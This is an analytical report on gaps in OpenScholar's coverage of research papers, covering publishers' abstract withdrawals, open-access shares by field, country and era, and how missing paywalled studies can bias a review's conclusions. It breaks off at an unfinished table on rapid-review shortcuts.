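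### Publishers are withdrawing abstracts

OpenScholar can use abstracts of paywalled papers only while open indexes can supply them, and OpenAlex has removed abstracts from two of the largest publishers. It removed those of Springer Nature's closed articles first, in November 2022, according to Kramer (2024) in *More open abstracts?*. Users noticed the following spring, and Augustyn (2023), in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, reported that most were gone, including those of *Nature*. Casey Meyer, an OpenAlex developer, replied that the team had to remove them because of copyright and licensing issues. Most of the abstracts had come from Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that Microsoft had since closed, and had no open licence.

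Elsevier's closed articles followed in November 2024. Kramer estimated that OpenAlex would lose about 1.1 million abstracts of recent articles and up to 11.5 million from all years.

In September 2025 the librarian Aaron Tay described the consequences in an essay, *The Petrol Tank for AI Discovery Might be Running Dry*. According to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025), OpenAlex by then had abstracts for only 22.5% of Elsevier's articles from 2022 to 2024. This fits Kramer's estimate, since a fall from 82% to 22.5% would mean a loss of 1.1 million abstracts if Elsevier published about 1.85 million articles in those years, which is plausible for a publisher of its size.

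The table also includes figures from Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit details of their papers. Publishers decide for themselves whether to include abstracts.

| Publisher | Index | Date of figure | Recent articles with an open abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | OpenAlex | October 2024 | 82% |
| Elsevier | OpenAlex | September 2025 | 22.5% |
| Elsevier | Crossref | October 2024 | None |
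| Springer Nature | OpenAlex | October 2024 | 48% |
| Springer Nature | Crossref | October 2024 | 34% |
| Taylor & Francis | Crossref | October 2024 | None |
| Wiley | Crossref | End of 2023 | 77% |
| All publishers | OpenAlex | October 2024 | 83% |
| All publishers | Crossref | October 2024 | 52% |

The Wiley figure comes from Crossref's *I4OA hall of fame 2023 edition* and covers articles from 2021 to 2023, while the others cover 2022 to 2024. No publisher should be expected to reach 100%, because editorials, letters and book reviews often have no abstract.

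Wiley, by contrast, began depositing abstracts in Crossref in August 2023, and the share of recent articles with an abstract in Crossref rose from 21% in September 2020 to 52% in October 2024. Kramer connects the withdrawals to the commercial value of abstracts for AI. Elsevier had announced its own AI tool, which relies heavily on abstracts, and had sold another developer the right to use and display them. In May 2026 Webster described publishers' restrictions as a continuing trend and added that publishers also worry about AI developers who collect their material with little control.

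#### What the withdrawals mean for OpenScholar

OpenScholar depends on Semantic Scholar, not OpenAlex, and the evidence that the same thing has happened there is anecdotal. It comes from a mailing-list thread that Kramer started, *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024). Tay wrote there that Elicit and Undermind, two AI search tools that use Semantic Scholar's data, had begun to display notices that certain abstracts were withheld at the content owner's request. Tay had seen this only for Springer and Elsevier. Undermind's developers confirmed that they were missing abstracts from some Springer journals. Such a notice does not prove that the abstract is gone from the index, since a tool may be allowed to search an abstract but not show it. OpenScholar, however, needs a copy of the text to pass to a language model.

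The stored collection is the least exposed of OpenScholar's three sources, because anyone who has downloaded version 2 or 3 keeps its abstracts whatever publishers do later. Version 2 ends in January 2023, well before Elsevier's withdrawal from OpenAlex. Version 3 runs to October 2024 and may already have some gaps, because Tay noticed problems with Elsevier abstracts in Elicit in August 2024. Any later version would probably have more gaps.

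The live search of Semantic Scholar is more exposed to missing abstracts. If the index cannot supply an abstract, the search may return only a title, which can rarely support more than the claim that a study exists. The web search may still help, because a publisher can withdraw an abstract from an index and still show it on its own site. An OpenAlex user reported in November 2025, in a thread called *abstract has some extra illegible characters*, that some papers had an empty abstract field although their web pages displayed an abstract. PubMed also shows abstracts of many paywalled papers, so biomedical questions have a fallback that questions in other fields may lack.

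The withdrawals therefore matter most for new paywalled papers. The collection cannot contain a paper published after October 2024, and a new paper has had little time to collect the citations that would raise its rank in the Semantic Scholar search. If its abstract is missing from Semantic Scholar too, OpenScholar can find it only if it is among the ten web results or an open-access paper has already described it.

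## Which fields, countries and periods are thinly covered

OpenScholar can hold a paper in full only if a free copy exists, so the percentage of a field's papers that are free to read limits how well the collection can cover that field. Physics and biomedicine have a reputation for openness, while chemistry, engineering, law and the humanities have the opposite reputation. These reputations are partly out of date for open access today, but they still describe OpenScholar's full texts fairly accurately.

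### Open shares by field

The most detailed recent figures come from France. In December 2024, the government checked which of the 160,000 French publications from 2023 were free to read. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2024* (2025) gives the results by discipline:

| Discipline | Open | Free copy in an archive | Free from the publisher |
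|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 67% | 42% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 64% | 53% |
| Physics and astronomy | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Basic biology | 77% | 61% | 63% |
| Earth sciences and ecology | 71% | 53% | 58% |
| Computer science | 65% | 52% | 31% |
| Engineering | 65% | 49% | 41% |
| Medical research | 60% | 37% | 54% |
| Humanities | 60% | 26% | 51% |
| Social sciences | 52% | 26% | 41% |
| All disciplines | 67% | 47% | 52% |

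Many papers are free in both places, so the last two columns add up to more than the first.

Physics has a high open share, as expected, but medical research is below average and level with the humanities. Chemistry has unexpectedly moved from the lower half of the list to near the top. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2021) measured chemistry's open share at only 48% in 2020, but the ministry has since changed its method, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

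The next edition, *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), put the overall share at 62%. The ministry attributes the drop to a technical change at Unpaywall, which lowered the figures for every year since 2013, and thinks the true share has been flat since 2022. The percentages in the table would probably be a few points lower under the new method.

French researchers publish more openly than most. Worldwide figures are lower and use broader groups of fields. Herb's *Snapshot 2024* (2025) counted the articles, reviews, books and chapters from 2024 that OpenAlex listed as open in May 2025. The open share was 52% in the life sciences, 49% in the health sciences, 41% in the social sciences and 38% in the physical sciences. OpenAlex groups physics with engineering, chemistry and computer science, so the 38% is a poor guide to physics alone. It counts the humanities as social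 sciences.

Open-access shares are lower over a longer period. *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026) analysed 28 million papers from 2009 to 2024 in Web of Science, a selective commercial index of journals. In that sample, 43% of biomedical papers were open, compared with 32% in the social sciences, 31% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 21% in the arts and humanities.

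Among the newest papers, the social sciences and humanities have caught up with science and medicine. In 2025, about 45% of their articles were free from the publisher under an open licence, one percentage point more than in science and medicine, according to *Open Access Uptake by Discipline* from STM, the trade association of academic publishers. STM doesn't separate the humanities from the social sciences, so the humanities alone may still lag. Even if they don't, most of the articles a historian needs from 2010 will be paywalled.

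The French ministry reports that fewer than half of doctoral theses in law and in literature are open, compared with over 90% in mathematics. This is only weak, indirect evidence about legal journals, because authors may close a thesis temporarily for reasons that don't apply to articles, such as a planned book.

### Why fields differ

Physicists and mathematicians have posted their papers on arXiv since the early 1990s. Chemists started posting preprints much later, but *Growing Open Access in Chemistry* (2026), from the American Chemical Society's publishing arm, reports a 67% increase in preprints since 2023.

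France's high figure for chemistry is probably due more to a rule at CNRS, the national research organisation, that researchers must deposit their publications in HAL, a public archive. According to CNRS's *Open science*, an interview with its open-data director, nearly 95% of its scientists' publications are now open. Chemists in countries without such a rule may publish far less openly, so the share of the world's chemistry that is free to read may be lower than 78%.

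Funders have similar rules. Since 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required the researchers it funds to deposit their papers in PubMed Central. In 2021 a mostly European group of funders began to require immediate open access under Plan S. Céspedes and colleagues found that papers supported by 36 large funders were more open than papers with other funding in every domain except the arts and humanities. They suggest that the exception may reflect the funders' preference for the natural sciences. Funders' mandates also don't cover scholars who write without a grant, as many in the humanities do.

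Grants also help authors pay the fees that many open journals charge, so publishing in these journals is easier in well-funded fields. In Web of Science, 24% of biomedical papers were gold open access, compared with 4% in the arts and humanities. Diamond journals, which charge neither authors nor readers, published 8.5% of arts and humanities papers but only 1.4% of biomedical ones.

Fee-based publishing has grown quickly. *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (2026) counts the articles each year for which authors could owe a fee. The count rises from 357,000 in 2019 to 1.2 million in 2025, although part of the increase is due to publishers whose data begin later. Universities increasingly pay through agreements that cover both subscriptions and open publication, and STM credits these agreements with opening up the social sciences and humanities.

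In chemistry and engineering, learned societies run many of the leading journals and often depend on subscription income. They too are publishing more open articles. ACS Publications, for example, went from 15,879 in 2023 to 22,932 in 2025. But this does not open the decades of older articles that reviewers also need.

In history or law, the standard work on a subject is often a book, and a collection of papers would probably not include it even if it were free. In France, 72% of journal articles from 2023 were open, compared with 67% of all publications, and the open share of books had fallen, according to Ouvrir la science's *Publication of the 2024 French Open Science Monitor* (2025).

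### The fields in the collection itself

The share of a field's papers that are free to read is an upper limit on the share OpenScholar has in full text, because Ai2 must also have found each free paper, converted it into text and kept it after filtering. S2ORC, which supplies the collection's full texts, contained 15.7 million papers in May 2026, while OpenAlex lists about 121 million free works. OpenAlex includes many theses and works in languages other than English that S2ORC does not aim to cover, but the gap is large even allowing for these.

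Soldaini and Lo do not give the field make-up of peS2o. Its records have no field labels either, but each has an identifier with which anyone can look up the paper's field in Semantic Scholar. Until someone does this for the whole dataset, the best substitute is a pair of tables by Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*. They count all of Semantic Scholar's records by field, and then the full texts in S2ORC. The counts date from January 2023, when Ai2 took the data for version 2 of peS2o. Dividing one by the other shows which fields have the most full texts for their size:

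| Field | All records | Full texts in S2ORC | Full texts per 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 million | 580,000 | 16 |
| Biology | 20.4 million | 2.2 million | 11 |
| Physics | 11.6 million | 1.2 million | 10 |
| Medicine | 31.8 million | 2.9 million | 9 |
| Psychology | 6.2 million | 540,000 | 9 |
| Computer science | 9.7 million | 810,000 | 8 |
| Materials science | 7.4 million | 400,000 | 5 |
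| Chemistry | 9.1 million | 430,000 | 5 |
| Engineering | 10.2 million | 390,000 | 4 |
| Economics | 6.2 million | 210,000 | 3 |
| Philosophy | 1.4 million | 30,000 | 2 |
| Law | 1.1 million | 20,000 | 2 |
| History | 3.4 million | 40,000 | 1 |

The figures in the last column are all low because the records include very old papers, works in other languages and entries with little more than a title. Coverage of recent English-language research is better. The differences between fields are more informative and closely match the fields' long-standing reputations. Mathematics, biology, physics and medicine rank highest, while chemistry, engineering, law and history are near the bottom.

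Chemistry is the clearest case of a field that can be open and still thinly covered in the collection. In France it is as open as physics, yet S2ORC had only half as many full texts per 100 records for chemistry as for physics. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since physicists had been posting papers to arXiv for three decades by January 2023, while much of chemistry's growth in open access was recent. The French figures also cover one year's publications from one country, whereas S2ORC covers papers from all years and countries.

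The mix of fields in the full texts differs from that of research as a whole in the same way. Medicine and biology account for 33% of the field labels on all records, but 45% of those on full texts. Chemistry, engineering and materials science fall from 17% to 11%, and history, art and philosophy from about 5% to 1%. These percentages leave out 60 million records that Semantic Scholar could not classify. They also describe S2ORC before peS2o's filters, which may have removed more papers from some fields than from others.

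The bias towards biomedicine dates back to at least 2019. *S2ORC*, the paper that introduced the dataset that year, reported training a language model on full texts that were 42.7% biomedical and 7.2% computer science. Both shares are close to those of January 2023.

Field coverage is less clear for version 3. *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (Verdi, Dalsgaard and Sinatra, 2026) gives percentages for the May 2026 release of S2ORC. Medicine still accounts for the largest share of the full texts (25.6%), followed by environmental science (10.4%), biology (9.0%) and engineering (8.3%). Taken at face value, the number of biology papers fell from 2.2 million to 1.4 million while the dataset as a whole grew by more than four million. A change in the labels probably explains the drop. Semantic Scholar assigns fields with software, and it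 replaced its original labels, which came from Microsoft, with its own. Engineering's share may have grown since 2023, but the two sets of figures can't show by how much.

These counts cover only full texts. Most of the collection consists of abstract-only records, and nobody has published their distribution by field. They may be spread more evenly than the full texts, because abstracts of paywalled papers are as easy to obtain in chemistry as in medicine. OpenScholar may therefore find many of the relevant papers in chemistry or engineering but have little information about their methods and results.

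### Countries and languages

The US NCSES's *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025) compares countries using science and engineering papers in Scopus, Elsevier's research index, with figures up to 2022. The table's last column comes from STM's *Open Access Uptake by Countries/Regions*, which covers all disciplines in 2024.

| Authors based in | Closed papers, 2022 | Gold papers, 2022 | Share of world output, 2024 |
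|---|---|---|---|
| India | 69% | 17% | 6% |
| China | 51–56% (range for 2012–2022) | 28% | 28% |
| United States | 48% | 22% | 11% |
| European Union and UK | 29% | 33% | UK and Germany 3% each |

A paper from India was more than twice as likely to be paywalled as one from Europe. The gap matters more each year because output from China and India has been growing by 11–12% a year, compared with 2% in the United States. STM's *OA Dashboard* attributes the persistence of subscription-only publishing partly to growth in countries where open access is less common.

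The effect is probably largest in engineering and the physical sciences. Elsevier's *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth* reports that subscription publishing remains strong in these fields, particularly in China and India. A review of battery materials, for example, may take its details mostly from European laboratories' papers even if Asian laboratories did much of the work.

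Papers from poorer countries are not consistently more likely to be closed. In 2022, only 24% of papers by authors in low-income countries were closed, compared with 57% in lower-middle-income countries such as India and 39% in high-income ones. But low-income countries produce few papers and account for less than 1% of the world's gold open-access articles.

Open-access papers can still be left out because of their language. Céspedes and colleagues found that papers backed by three Brazilian funders were open much more often outside the seven big publishers (70–71%) than in those publishers' journals (41–47%). But many Brazilian journals publish in Portuguese, and peS2o's language filter removes full texts that are not mainly in English. Verdi and colleagues estimate that 8–10% of the documents in S2ORC are not in English, so the loss happens when Ai2 turns S2ORC into peS2o.

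International indexes often don't list Chinese journals, so papers in them are missed whether or not they are open access. *Beyond openness* (2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang, a large Chinese database. OpenAlex covered 70% of Wanfang's journals in biology and 64% in medicine, but 34% in industrial technology, 30% in economics and 19% in philosophy and religion. Semantic Scholar's coverage may differ, but a reviewer who needs Chinese engineering or social science research should assume that OpenScholar misses most papers from Chinese journals in those fields.

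### Publishers

Publishers that make all their articles free, such as MDPI and PLOS, probably account for a larger share of the collection's full texts than of the research literature. Large publishers that also sell subscriptions make only some of their articles free. Springer Nature's *2025 Open Access Report* puts the open share of its primary research at 53% for 2025, a figure that excludes reviews in its Nature journals.

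OpenScholar is also more likely to lack the abstracts of paywalled papers from Springer Nature and Elsevier, the two publishers whose abstracts OpenAlex removed.

A study's chance of being used in an OpenScholar answer can therefore depend heavily on where it was published. If the most prestigious journals in a field are mostly paywalled, an OpenScholar review of that field will rely more on other journals for details. Readers can check for this by looking at where the cited papers appeared.

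### Older papers and embargoes

Until 2020, about three-quarters of the articles that Céspedes and colleagues studied were not open access. Open access then grew quickly, so a collection limited to free full texts is weighted towards recent years. But a materials scientist looking for the original measurements behind a standard value, or a psychologist tracing a scale to its first validation study, often needs a paper from the 1980s or 1990s.

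NCSES reports a smaller fall in the share of papers that are closed, from 58% in 2003 to 45% in 2022. But its 2003 categories cover only about three-quarters of papers, because Scopus could not determine the access status of the rest. Many of those were probably closed too, which would make the true decline larger. Even as the closed share fell, the number of closed papers published each year more than doubled, so the number of papers missing from the collection is still growing.

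OpenScholar's live search partly compensates for classic papers missing from the collection, because it ranks results by citations. But it can supply only their abstracts, so a reviewer who wants to check the methods or data of a paywalled classic needs the full paper.

Embargoes cause a temporary gap among recent papers. Until July 2025, the NIH let its researchers wait up to twelve months after publication before their papers became free in PubMed Central. Version 3 of peS2o ends in October 2024, so a paywalled NIH-funded paper from the preceding year could still have been under embargo when Ai2 gathered the data. The collection would then include only its abstract, if anything. Anyone can now read that paper for free, but the stored copy of the collection is not updated automatically. The NIH has since abolished the delay, which will help future versions.

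Publishers may close bronze papers again after making them free to read. *Sampling nodes and hyperedges via random walks on large hypergraphs* (2025), which tested a sampling method on OpenAlex, estimated that bronze is more common in the health and life sciences than in other fields. Medical reviewers are therefore the most likely to find OpenScholar citing the full text of an article they can no longer open.

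### An estimate for two fields

Suppose one reviewer needs 100 journal articles in biomedicine and another needs 100 in the arts and humanities. All are in English and appeared between 2009 and 2022, so version 2 of the collection could include them. A rough estimate of how many it holds requires five assumptions:

1. **Open share.** The articles are as open as the Web of Science average that Céspedes and colleagues found for 2009–2024, which is 43.5% in biomedicine and 21.4% in the arts and humanities.
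2. **Papers obtained.** Ai2 obtained the text of either all the free papers or half of them. The first case is an upper limit. The second comes from a rough check on version 1 of peS2o, which kept 67.6 million English-language records, 12% of them full texts. If 35% of those papers were free, as in Web of Science, and 73% of the texts passed the filters, the figure should have been about 26%, or twice as high.
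3. **Full-text filters.** In both fields, 73% of the full texts pass, which is the overall rate for S2ORC.
4. **Available abstracts.** Semantic Scholar has an abstract for 83% of the remaining biomedical papers, the rate for recent articles in OpenAlex in October 2024. For the humanities the assumed rate is 50%. This is a guess, based on the fact that many humanities articles have no abstract.
5. **Scanning-error test.** Of the abstracts that passed version 1's filters, 51% also pass the test that Ai2 added in version 2. This too is an overall rate.

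For biomedicine, if Ai2 obtained half the free papers, the number of full texts is 43.5 × 0.5 × 0.73, or about 16. Of the other 84 papers, 84 × 0.83 × 0.51, or about 36, are in the collection as abstracts. The remaining 48 are missing. The same steps give the other columns:

| Of 100 relevant articles | Biomedicine, all free papers obtained | Biomedicine, half obtained | Humanities, all free papers obtained | Humanities, half obtained |
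|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Abstract only | 29 | 36 | 22 | 24 |
| Not at all | 39 | 48 | 62 | 68 |

Biomedicine has twice as many full texts as the humanities in both cases, but OpenScholar would still have the full text of at most one in three relevant biomedical papers. The gap between the fields may be wider than this, because Kinney and colleagues' counts imply about six times as many full texts per 100 records in medicine and biology as in history, art and philosophy. However, their records include many works that are not journal articles.

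The number of missing papers is the least certain result because it depends heavily on the fifth assumption. The test targets scanned text, whereas recent articles usually have clean digital text. If every abstract passed, the biomedical reviewer in the second column would have 16 full texts, 70 abstracts and 14 missing papers. The humanities reviewer in the last column would have 8 full texts, 46 abstracts and 46 missing papers. Neither reviewer's number of full texts would change.

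Including books would make the humanities result worse. If 40 of the 100 works were books and the collection held none of them, the humanities reviewer would have the full text of only 5 to 10 works and the abstracts of 13 or 14.

The estimate covers only the stored collection, not the few papers that the live searches may add.

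## Whether the missing papers change a review's conclusions

A review made with OpenScholar can reach the right conclusion even though the collection lacks the full text of most relevant papers. To show that the gaps led a review astray, a critic has to establish four things:

1. Some relevant papers are missing.
2. The missing papers differ from the included ones.
3. The difference bears on the question.
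4. The difference is large enough to make the conclusion wrong.

Missing papers make a review incomplete but not necessarily biased. If they resemble a random sample of the literature, the review only loses precision. For example, if the collection has 12 of 20 equally large trials, the confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is, would be about 29% wider than with all 20.

The missing papers may also differ in a way that doesn't matter. Paywalled trials of a breathing exercise might be ten years older on average than open ones, but this systematic difference doesn't affect the answer if the exercise worked equally well in both periods. And if including the missing trials would only have changed the estimated benefit from falling asleep eleven minutes sooner to ten minutes sooner, few readers would decide differently.

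### The size of the error in an average

If a review estimates an average effect, the error from missing studies is:

error = (share missing) × (mean of included studies − mean of missing studies)

Suppose 12 open trials of a treatment have an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how much outcomes vary between people) and 8 paywalled trials have an average of 0.25. The average of all 20 trials is (12 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.25) / 20, or 0.34. A review of the open trials alone would report 0.40, which is 0.06 too high. This error equals the paywalled share of the trials times the difference between the two averages, or 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.25).

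If the missing and available studies have the same mean result, the error is zero even when most of the studies are missing. If few studies are missing, even a large difference between the two means has little effect.

A meta-analysis, which combines several studies into one estimate, usually gives larger studies more weight. The "share missing" is then the missing studies' share of the total weight. If the eight paywalled trials were small and had only 15% of the weight, the error would be about 0.02. The formula is only approximate for methods that recalculate the weights whenever the set of studies changes.

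The share of papers missing varies a lot. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes another AI research system limited to open literature, puts the open share of new publications at 46–50%. Clinical trials tend to be more open. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 77% of 750 trials with results in journals were free to read, compared with 59% in a similar German sample. *Equity in Orthopaedic Knowledge, Open-Access Trends Among the Top 1,000 Cited Articles* found that only 27.6% of the 1,000 most-cited papers in orthopaedic surgery were free to read.

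The table applies these shares to the example, keeping the averages of 0.40 and 0.25:

| Literature | Paywalled share | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Trials from California universities | 23% | 0.03 |
| Trials from German university hospitals | 41% | 0.06 |
| New publications in all fields | 50–54% | 0.08 |
| Most-cited orthopaedic papers | 72% | 0.11 |

For OpenScholar, the share of papers missing also depends on the question. If the collection includes a paywalled trial's abstract, the trial is missing only for questions the abstract doesn't answer. Free papers that aren't in the collection increase the share further.

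OpenScholar's language model summarizes a few passages in words and does not calculate averages. The formula therefore describes the error a reader makes by treating the cited trials as all the evidence.

### Questions that one paper can decide

Missing a few papers usually changes an average only slightly, because each study contributes only part of the result. It can matter more for rare harms, because one paper may contain every case. Suppose 20 trials of a sleeping pill have 500 participants each, and the only cases of liver failure are three people in one paywalled trial. The rate across all 20 trials is 3 in 10,000, but a review of the other 19 would find no cases among 9,500 people.

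The formula gives an error of only 0.03 percentage points, but the reader will conclude that the trials found no liver failure when they found three cases. Zero cases among 9,500 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. A language model given only passages without any cases may not mention this.

A single missing paper can also change a review's conclusion about whether something has ever been shown. If only one study has found that a drug passes into breast milk, a review that omits it may wrongly conclude that no study has found this. Adding more studies that never measured the drug in milk would not correct the error.

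A single paper also matters a lot when there are few studies, which is common in medicine. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* found a median of four studies per meta-analysis across 2,512 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. Missing one of four equally weighted studies means missing 25% of the total weight.

### Whether open and paywalled studies get different results

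Few researchers have directly compared the effect sizes of open-access and paywalled studies. *Aerobic Intermittent Hypoxic Training Is Not Beneficial for Maximal Oxygen Uptake*, a meta-analysis of training in low-oxygen air, includes one such comparison. Open-access studies reported significantly larger effects on peak power output than other studies did (p = 0.005), but the difference for maximal oxygen uptake, a measure of endurance, was not statistically significant (p = 0.170).

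The open-access studies were also newer and came from different countries, so open access may not be the reason for the larger effects. A review limited to the open-access studies would still have overestimated the effect on power output, because selection bias arises whenever access is correlated with results, whatever the cause.

*Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* compared scores on a standard insomnia questionnaire in 28 trials of digital therapy for insomnia. The scores did not differ significantly between open-access and subscription articles, either in the treated groups (p = 0.437) or in the control groups (p = 0.494). With so few trials, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

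#### Funding

The same insomnia study did find that trials with possible sponsorship bias were more often open access (p = 0.022). *E-publication bias* (2010), a note from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a similar finding from an older study of articles in the *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases*. In that study, Jakobsen and colleagues found that author-paid open access made industry-funded research more accessible than other research, which might favour pro-industry results.

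Company-funded trials are more often open access, likely because companies can easily pay publication fees. If these trials also report better results for the company's product, a collection of open papers will make the product look better than it is. But neither study shows that this happens. The rheumatology study was small and covered one journal, and in the insomnia trials the difference in sponsorship was not accompanied by a significant difference in scores.

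Public funders' deposit rules work in the opposite direction, because they make many trials with no commercial sponsor free to read. Which influence is stronger probably depends on the field and the years covered. Missing papers are a greater concern in a review of a commercial product than in a review of soil bacteria, for example.

#### Quality

*Effects of Open Access* (2024), a literature review, found no differences in quality between open and closed publications in the studies it analysed. This matters because if open-access studies were of lower quality, a review based on them could be wrong even if it included many of them.

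*Systematic review and pooled analysis of randomized controlled trials* examined 406 trials from the Gulf states and found no significant link between open access and the quality of a trial's methods. For example, among trials from 2006–2018, 55.6% of the open-access ones and 56.9% of the others had a low risk of bias from the method used to randomly assign participants to groups. The results for 1990–2005 are less informative because that period had only 13 open-access trials.

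Two sets of equally well-run trials can have different average effects because they studied different patients or doses. The quality comparisons therefore rule out lower quality as a reason why open papers might be misleading, but they don't rule out differences like these.

### FUTON bias

People worried about what readers miss by preferring convenient papers before AI search existed. In a 2002 letter to *The Lancet*, quoted in the Japanese commentary *FUTONバイアス*, Wentz proposed the name FUTON bias, for "full text on the Net". Wentz suggested that this bias might affect daily clinical practice as publication bias and language bias affect systematic reviews. Wentz thought it would affect students and staff with little search experience, but not researchers used to comprehensive searches.

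This exception does not apply to OpenScholar, because even an experienced searcher cannot turn off its restriction to open-access papers and has to use other tools as well.

Murali, Murali and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of FUTON and NAA bias on visibility of research*, looked for signs of the bias in 324 journals on heart disease, kidney disease, rheumatology and immunology. They compared the journals' impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles:

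| What was online | Journals | Mean impact factor |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 124 | 3.24 |
| Abstracts only | 138 | 1.64 |
| No abstract | 62 | 0.14 |

Leading journals may have put their articles online sooner, so the table does not show that online access caused the difference. Murali and colleagues therefore compared changes in impact factor across 159 journals that predate the internet. Journals with full text online did not gain significantly more than those with only abstracts online (P = .17), although among cardiology journals they did (P = .04). Full text online is also not necessarily free, since subscription journals can be online too.

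An experiment provides better evidence that free access changes what people read. For *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) randomly made some of 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals free and left the others behind a paywall. The free articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 24% fewer abstract downloads, so readers who could open the whole paper apparently did so instead of reading only the abstract.

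In *An exploratory analysis of PubMed's free full-text limit on citation retrieval*, Krieger, Richter and Austin (2008) searched PubMed for four clinical questions in physical therapy, with and without its filter for free full text. The filter cut the results to 11.1% of the original number. Some of the papers it removed were systematic reviews and randomized trials, which are among the strongest kinds of medical evidence.

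A search today would lose far fewer papers, because many more are free than in 2008. OpenScholar also has abstracts of some paywalled papers, whereas the free-text filter removed those papers completely. Krieger and colleagues give good evidence that such a filter can remove important papers, but they did not test whether the loss changed the answers to their four questions.

### Citations

Many researchers have asked whether open-access papers get more citations. OpenScholar uses citation counts in its ranking, so if papers get extra citations merely because they are free, they have an advantage in the ranking as well as the advantage of having their full text in the collection.

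Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman (2021), in *Is the open access citation advantage real?*, reviewed 134 studies of whether open-access papers are cited more. An advantage appeared in 64 studies, 37 found none, 32 found one only in part of their data, and one was inconclusive. Langham-Putrow and colleagues judged only three studies to have a low risk of bias, of which one found an advantage, one found none, and one found an advantage only in part of its data.

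Comparing citations of open-access and subscription papers is difficult because authors may choose to make their best papers free, and those papers would have attracted more citations anyway. Free copies may also appear earlier, which gives them more time to collect citations. *Does Open Access Really Increase Impact?* (2022) and *On the culture of open access* (2023) both argue for comparing open-access papers with a control group of similar papers in subscription journals.

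*Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) found that open-access papers had about 16–17% more citations after adjusting for publication year, number of authors, journal impact factor and the share of paywalled references. These adjustments cannot fully account for each paper's quality, so free access may not explain the whole difference. Even if it did, the effect on OpenScholar's ranking would probably be minor, because some papers have a hundred times as many citations as others on the same subject.

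In the same analysis, papers with a larger share of paywalled references were themselves cited more. This may mean that paywalled papers are useful for writing influential work, or only that influential authors tend to work at universities with good subscriptions.

For a reviewer, the reason open-access papers get more citations matters more than the size of the advantage. Extra citations due to easier access are not evidence about a paper's results. But if authors choose to make the papers with their most striking results free, the open papers will overstate the average effect.

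The orthopaedic figures give some reason to doubt that paywalls mainly hide the most influential work. Only 27.6% of the 1,000 most-cited papers were free, but an earlier estimate for systematic reviews of muscles and bones was even lower, at 18–20%. The two figures are based on different definitions of open access, so they do not show that influential papers are more open, but they do suggest that the low share is not limited to influential papers. Age explains much of the low share among the most-cited papers. None of those from the 1980s were free, compared with 63.6% of those published since 2020.

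### A review repeated without its open-access filter

The most direct test is to do a review with only open-access papers and then repeat it with all papers. Pleșea-Condratovici, Vlase and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Anxiety Among Medical, Dental, and Nursing Students*, did this for part of the Balkans without planning it as an experiment. They estimated the percentage of students with anxiety symptoms above a set threshold. Their first searches of PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science used an open-access filter. After peer reviewers commented on the restriction, they removed the filter and searched again in October 2026.

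| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Different records found | 122 | 166 |
| Studies included | 8 | 9 |
| Average prevalence of anxiety | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Lowest prevalence in any study | 16.9% | 14.7% |

The filter had hidden 44 records, or 27% of the total, but only one met the criteria for inclusion. That study, of medical and nursing students in Osijek, Croatia, had the lowest prevalence of the nine included studies. The formula predicts that omitting it would cause an error of 1/9 × (29.4 − 14.7), or 1.6 percentage points. The actual change was 1.9 points. The two figures differ because the researchers transformed the percentages before averaging them and did not weight every study equally.

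The change is small compared with the uncertainty of the result. The 95% confidence interval for the nine studies runs from 20.2% to 35.5%, so the old average is well inside it. The studies' results also vary so much that Pleșea-Condratovici and colleagues expect the prevalence in a new setting to be anywhere from 5.3% to 58.6%.

When the researchers left out each of the nine studies in turn, the average ranged from 26.0% to 29.4%. It was highest without the Osijek study, which the filter happened to exclude.

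The absence of the Osijek study would have misled a reader interested only in Croatia much more than one interested in the whole region, because it was one of only three Croatian studies. The other two reported prevalences of 31.6% and 39.6%, a simple average of 35.6%. Including the Osijek study lowers the average by seven points, to 28.6%.

This is one review of a subject with few studies, so it cannot show how often a filter changes a conclusion. OpenScholar might also have found the Osijek study's abstract and used the prevalence, if it reported one.

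Pleșea-Condratovici and colleagues argue for removing the filter because open-access status is unrelated to a study's quality or population, and because the filter can introduce availability bias. These reasons are in tension. If access had no relation to anything that affects the results, the filter would make the review less precise but would not bias it. The filter is risky because nobody can know beforehand whether such a relation exists.

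#### A reason to use only free papers

Some reviewers accept that risk on purpose. *Vasomotor Symptoms and Their Association with Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms*, a 2026 review about menopause, included only papers with a free full text in English. Its authors wanted any reader to be able to check every number against the original paper without a university subscription, especially because later papers in their field often restate earlier results inaccurately.

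The argument has some force for OpenScholar too, since the user of an AI-written review has to check its citations. But checking shows only whether the cited papers support the text, and cannot reveal a contrary result in a paper the review leaves out. The menopause review acknowledges that its strategy was "a pragmatic and not an exhaustive" one.

### Evidence from other ways of leaving out studies

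Nobody appears to have repeated a large number of meta-analyses using only their open-access studies. But researchers have tested other shortcuts, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

*Rapid reviews*, as the name suggests, save time by searching less. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applied several such shortcuts to the 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses, which had 16,088 studies between them:

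| Shortcut | Studies kept |
|---|---|
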